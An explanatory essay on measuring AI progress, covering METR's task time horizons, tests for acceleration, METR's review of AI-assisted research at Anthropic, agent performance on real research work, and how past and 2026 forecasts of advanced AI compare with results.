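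Gregory Lewis objects, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that no capability scale has units of equal size, unlike degrees Celsius. An index can rank models, but the formula its makers chose determines whether the step from 130 to 140 equals the step from 140 to 150. Stretching the upper part of the scale would turn steady progress into acceleration. The objection is strong against claims that the pace changed gradually, but weaker against claims that it changed suddenly at a particular date, because stretching a scale smoothly can't create a sharp corner in a straight line.

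### Task length as a yardstick

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes an original set ranging from single steps that take a developer one to 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

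METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one person who takes twice as long and another who takes half as long cancel out. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

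P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

An agent with h at 60 minutes and k at 1 has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, 50% for a one-hour task and 20% for a four-hour task. Its 50% horizon is therefore one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. With k at 0.5, the 80% horizon would be under four minutes, so two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ greatly in reliability.

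A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. METR gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

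METR's first results, in March 2025, showed the 50% horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised the task set, which grew from 170 tasks to 228, and doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more. The doubling time depends on the tasks and even more on the starting year:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks |
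|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The 131-day doubling time is about 4.3 months. In November 2026 METR estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year.

The doubling time shrinks on both sets of tasks, so growth has accelerated even in proportional terms. But the revision also made the trend steeper, though the models were the same. It cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Between the GPT-4 of March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon rose from 5.4 to 289 minutes on the old tasks, doubling every 5.6 months. On the new tasks it rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, doubling every five months.

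The upper end of the scale is especially uncertain. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the latest rate. The time horizon was meant to avoid saturation, but it needs ever longer tasks, which are expensive to write and to test on people.

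Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure provides almost no substantive information. METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and its tasks are scored automatically, rarely penalize mistakes and involve no other people or programs. METR has acknowledged most of the problems with the tasks. The people it timed also lacked an employee's background knowledge, so they probably took longer than an employee would.

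These faults affect the level of the horizons more than the trend. If every human time is overstated by a factor of three, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. The trend is wrong only if the error changes with the length of the task. Suppose METR's times are overstated by a factor of two for one-hour tasks and a factor of eight for eight-hour tasks. An agent whose measured horizon went from one hour to eight would really have gone from 30 minutes to one hour, which is one doubling instead of three. An error of this kind is possible, because lack of background knowledge may well slow people down more on a long project than on a short one.

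### Testing for a bend

A curve with more adjustable parameters can nearly always fit past data more closely than a straight line, so a close fit is poor evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compares curves by how well they predict later scores. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, predicted scores over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

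It compared eight shapes. One was a single straight line, another consisted of separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a third was a line with at most one bend. The remaining five steepened continuously, and the most extreme of them reached infinity on a definite date. Epoch AI tried all eight on four measures:

| Measure | What it covers | Speed-up since 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | Yes |
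| METR's 50% horizon, as a logarithm | Mostly software tasks | Yes |
| Combined maths index | Several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Programming with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

On the three measures that sped up, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI checked that the result didn't come merely from companies releasing models more often, which can make progress look faster when a chart counts each release as a point.

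Two straight lines describe a change from one steady pace to another. On each measure taken alone, however, some continuously steepening curves, which describe a pace that keeps rising, did about as well. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but poor evidence about whether it is still speeding up. Because the test used the logarithm of METR's time horizon, even a straight line on that measure represents exponential growth.

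The three measures cover mainly mathematics and programming, where companies can check answers automatically and so train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere. The exception, WeirdML, fits this explanation because developers have not concentrated on tasks that allow so few attempts and no tools. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real speedup could have gone undetected.

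It is less clear when the bend came. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places it in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1. If that date were exact, reasoning models could not have started the speed-up. Such dates are imprecise, though, when only a few models mark the frontier each year. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an example from Anthropic's models up to Claude Mythos Preview, of April 2026:

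| Model at which the new trend starts | Before, points a year | After, points a year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28× |

The measured speed-up more than doubles when the bend moves by one model. With the later bend, the new trend covers only two months, so one unusually good model determines it.

The alternative to all these curves is a plateau. A language model's basic ability and its ability to reason may each follow an S-shaped curve, in which case reasoning would bring a burst of growth that later fades. METR considers an S-curve a poor fit because it has seen no slowing in the growth of the horizon. It adds that the early part of such a curve looks like exponential growth, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. For example, if two quantities start at 1 and at first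 double every year, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000, they stand at 7.5 and 7.9 after three years. The record therefore can't rule out a plateau, but any date for one based on the curve alone would be a guess.

Revenue growth is a check on acceleration that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Throughout, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Combined growth can rise even when each company grows at a constant rate, because the faster-growing one makes up more of the total each year. For example, if a company with revenue of 10 grows 3.5-fold a year and one with revenue of 1 grows tenfold, their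 total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Todd thinks the real test is whether Anthropic can keep up its rate once it has most of the revenue.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Published scores cover only models that companies have released. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In their summary, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

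The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had recently published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that there were three of these models and that their training runs ended between July and October.

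METR estimates that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. On the simplest reading, a company working at twice its old pace would work at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic employees told METR staff that AI helps mainly as an assistant and makes few contributions entirely on its own.

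In informal polls, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because respondents gave their answers little thought and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic's staff also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies each researcher's effective output more than doubled, but only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

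Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, which is a modest reason to trust its judgement, since the finding did not simply confirm its expectations.

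Some objections deserve more weight than the general complaint about secrecy. METR itself raises the possibility that Anthropic's progress in 2023–25 was unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look fast. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of the public acceleration was Anthropic catching up with the frontier. Catching up is easier than leading, but that can't explain gains that continued after Anthropic had caught up.

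The cause is also open to dispute. Training compute is only part of a company's computing, because researchers need a great deal more to test ideas. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, while leaving open how much came from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula to show why this matters:

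rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. Doubling both labour and compute doubles the rate, but doubling labour alone raises it only 1.46-fold. Doubling the rate without extra compute would take 3.5 times as much labour. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and once Tadepalli counts that compute separately, AI's share of the speed-up falls below 50%. The two estimates partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made compute more useful, one could fairly credit AI with some of the resulting speed-up, but a limit on research compute would still have prevented that speed-up.

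Other companies' figures also call for caution. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt, its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, and the company attributed an unusually strong new model to more compute and organisational investment. On 29 November, however, The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. These statements can both be true if each improvement is harder to find than the last, because AI may have kept progress from slowing.

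OpenAI lies between the two. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The first rate is 17% higher, a much smaller increase than Anthropic's 90%, but the two periods overlap, which hides part of any change.

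The exact factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it might meet this definition imminently. Cotra (2026), who did not work on METR's report, reads it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as evidence that the company already had. The factor's plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so the public evidence can't settle whether it is above or below 2.

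### Benchmarks and ordinary research work

Benchmarks tend to use tasks with clear instructions and automatic marking, but much work has neither. The first large sets of figures on how agents perform in ordinary use came from the AI companies in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. Success rates also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

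Naam uses such figures to argue that the well-known charts are badly misleading about real work. After an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon roughly doubled with each five-point rise on the Epoch index. On this basis, the estimated horizons for newer models are about six hours, 41 times Google's figure, and about nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's.

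Part of the gap was expected. METR has always warned that it measures its horizon on tidy tasks and against people without background knowledge, and Naam notes that experts in a field were thought to be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because at 80% success OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts.

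A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates supports this and adds a complication. Treat the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middles of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, and put METR's kind of curve through the two success rates for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
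| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% point doubled in about five months, not much slower than METR's trend since 2023, while the 80% point hardly moved. These estimates are rough, because all four lengths lie outside the range of the data and two points aren't enough to check the shape of the curve. But they suggest that agents improved a great deal at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The OpenAI data therefore suggest rapid progress in what agents can sometimes do, but little in what they can be left to do unsupervised. On METR's benchmark, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

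OpenAI gives a reason to distrust either trend, which is that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents as the agents improved. If they moved on to harder tasks, the success rates understate progress, and if they learned to avoid what agents do badly, the rates overstate it. A benchmark with fixed tasks doesn't have this problem, so the two kinds of evidence have opposite weaknesses. METR says it may have underestimated Anthropic's acceleration, partly because there are signs that the company's index has sometimes grown more slowly than its models' real-world effects.

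Much of the remaining gap seems to come from judgement, which automatic scoring tests poorly. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it assessed the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It has also tried agents on an open research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

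The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes the experiment. Human contributors needed about 16 hours, or some $2,500, for each further 1% gain in speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The best model was cheaper than human contributors only up to a budget of about $3,300. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original.

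OpenAI's researchers still describe a similar weakness in the stronger models they now use. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that agents struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can need substantial correction. The researchers who handled the main training run of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights (Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026)). Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

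## Past forecasts compared with what happened

Capability indices and time horizons compare new AI systems with older ones. Comparing past forecasts with results shows whether AI could do more or less by a given date than well-informed people had expected. A forecast can be wrong because progress sped up or slowed down, or because the forecaster had misjudged its speed all along.

### Predictions that came too early

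In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. He expected them to match the brain's problem-solving ability within ten years. In 1985, at the end of the 25 years, the field's best-known successes were expert systems such as XCON, each limited to one narrow job. Even if the earliest of today's forecasts proves correct, Simon's will have been off by more than 40 years.

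Thomas Haigh, who quotes these predictions in Communications of the ACM, notes that people also made overoptimistic forecasts about computer graphics and databases in the same era. Those technologies eventually surpassed the forecasts, but Simon's approach to AI never fulfilled his predictions.

The claims made for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron are harder to score. The *New York Times* reported in 1958 that the Navy expected a walking, talking machine. It also predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and instantly translate speech. Neural networks did both in the 2010s. Because the predictions had no deadline, they could count as a success or as a miss of more than 50 years. It is also unclear how much of the forecast came from Rosenblatt and how much from the Navy or the reporter.

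### Results that came early

The best-known later misses were forecasts that expected progress to be slower than it was. Of the Go forecasts mentioned earlier, Bostrom's was about eight years too late, while Yamashita's, which simply extended the trend, was off by only a year.

In August 2021, Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group set up a contest with prize money in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% by 30 June 2022, and the actual best score was 50.3%.

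The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, so about four years of expected progress took less than one. On the percentage scale, the score rose 7.5 times as much as they predicted. On the scale that capability indices use, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, it rose 3.9 times as much:

(ln(0.503/0.497) − ln(0.069/0.931)) ÷ (ln(0.127/0.873) − ln(0.069/0.931)) = 2.61 ÷ 0.67 = 3.9

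Google published the winning result on the date the forecasts were for. If it had published a day later, the miss would have been much smaller, although the result would still have come years early. The contest website also limited how uncertain a forecast could be. That limit can't fully explain the miss, because the 2022 score was also high compared with a forecast made without such limits, which Steinhardt had paid another group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to produce. The score was already at about the 75th percentile of what Samotsvety expected for 2026. Steinhardt had found the contest forecasts surprisingly high, and he recalled in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that other experts had underestimated progress too.

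A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 participants, some of them experts and others "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events of many kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
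| Score reached on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happens, so the Olympiad result alone doesn't prove that the superforecasters were wrong. Better language models improved all four results, so it is fairer to treat the four errors as one large misjudgement of language models than as separate ones. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'.

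### Counting the forecasts that nobody remembers

People repeat the 12.7% and 2.3% forecasts because they missed so badly. A collection of famous misses would make progress look surprising even if forecasters were usually right. Scoring every question in a contest, including the dull ones, corrects for this.

In Steinhardt's contest, scores on two of the other three benchmarks also rose faster than expected. Progress was slower than expected on the fourth, which tested whether image classifiers could withstand deliberately misleading changes to pictures.

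Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a later survey, in which 421 people predicted where things would stand at the end of 2025:

| Quantity | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
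| OSWorld, simple jobs on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Together, the three exercises include 13 results on benchmarks or at the Olympiad. Nine were clearly above the forecast, two were below it and two were almost exactly as expected. The tendency to underestimate AI is therefore real, not just a product of selective memory, although MATH and MMLU are each counted twice.

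The forecasts for 2025 were much closer than the earlier ones, but they don't show that experts in general had learned to predict AI. Most of the 421 respondents came through the newsletter and social media of AI Digest, which ran the survey, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even this group underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that even with a more accurate figure of $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents assumed would have given only $19.2 billion.

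In the 2022 tournament, experts overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost less than half what it did.

### Surprise without a break in the trend

A result can surprise a forecaster and still follow the trend in earlier measurements. Suppose a model's time horizon has risen from 10 to 80 minutes in a year, doubling every four months. A forecaster who expects another 70-minute rise will predict 150 minutes for the following year. If the doubling continues, the horizon will reach 640 minutes, about four times the forecast, even though the trend has not changed.

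Wiblin (2026) points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the public saw GPT-5 as a flop in 2025, although it was exactly on the existing trend in capabilities. In October of that year, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" that would take a decade to fix. Two months later, after trying newer agents, he compared the change in his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. Over the same months, the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at the faster pace that began with the first reasoning models.

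The 2022 MATH result surprised almost everyone, but there was hardly a trend for it to break, because the benchmark was new and only a few models had been tested on it. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on another benchmark, LAMBADA, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Large early gains on other new benchmarks would have been a reason to assign a higher probability to high scores on MATH.

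Extending a trend is often more accurate than using judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but neither individual forecasters nor the median beat a simple formula that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about things that change slowly.

But the formula fails when the trend breaks. METR's time horizon was doubling about every seven months until mid-2024, and at that rate it would have risen 11-fold over the next two years. With the four-month doubling time that Wiblin gives for the period since then, the rise would be 64-fold. Trends measured over short periods can also produce absurd forecasts. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was growing at a rate of 85-fold a year. If that continued, it would equal world economic output in early 2028.

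### How researchers' expectations moved

The best record of long-range forecasts comes from AI Impacts, which since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It instead asks some participants when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

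The number of respondents comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates for the latest survey come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Years ahead | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
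| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Over eight years, researchers' expected wait for AI that can do every task fell by 27 years. Eight years of that drop came from time passing, and the other 19 came from researchers moving their forecast to an earlier date. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The second question gives much later dates, which is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. In 2024 the answers were 56 years apart, and the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. Different people answer the two questions, so no respondent has to notice the contradiction. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers, which would give a date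 between them.

Smaller changes in wording also matter, such as asking for the year in which the probability reaches 50% instead of the probability by a given year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted, puts the effect of such differences at ten to 15 years. That is as large as the whole change between 2022 and 2023, so forecast dates can be compared only if the question stayed the same. For example, an older poll in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025, first published in 2016) gave a median of 2040–50. It asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is an easier standard, so it doesn't show that experts became more pessimistic before 2016.

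AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024, when reasoning models were three months old. About 10% of those invited replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because the survey draws its names from conferences where those companies now publish less.

### The spread of dates in 2026

Forecasts made in 2026 differ more than the survey's two questions might suggest, because the most optimistic dates are now so near.

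| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
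| The institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The first two rows are from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, whose group also wrote the scenario "AI 2027". Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The other rows are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

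Some of the difference comes from how the milestones are defined. The first milestone concerns one occupation inside one company. The panel's milestone requires a system that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists, which could take time.

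The date of 2050 is also conditional on the milestone coming before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057 on the experts' figures.

But definitions can't account for the whole gap, because the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The AI Futures Project gives AI a 35–65% chance of being better than top experts before 2028. The panel's experts gave it a 25% chance of being better than nine professionals in ten by 2039, or about 20% without the condition, even though that standard is lower.

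They also had different evidence. The panel answered before most of the year's mathematical results and before METR examined the pace of work at Anthropic. That examination was the largest single influence on the November forecasts. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold, the speedup they now infer from METR's findings. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028.

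The AI Futures Project supports its new dates with several calculations. One extends the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, and gives July or September 2027 for the AI researcher. Another extends employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work and gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's findings, gives February 2027. The results are fairly close, but most of the calculations use data from Anthropic, so an error in the data could affect several at once. The dates also depend on AI getting much better at research judgement, which OpenAI's researchers still find weak in their agents.

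Forecasters have moved their AGI dates both earlier and later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) tracks when individuals expect AGI. In 2025, only one of them moved their date earlier, but between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. Good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because their current forecast should already include any change they can foresee.

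Recent results suggest that short-term progress is faster than the panel expected. Its experts predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts did not expect eight hours until 2030, but if the estimate of about nine hours for OpenAI's newer models is correct, AI has already passed that. Skilled forecasters on the other side of the debate also underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey about 2025, made new predictions in January 2026. By early March, her prediction for software time horizons already looked too low, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

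Accuracy over a year or two is a poor guide to whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the survey about 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. One reason is that people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. His disagreement with Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is largely about how well benchmark scores indicate the ability to do real work.
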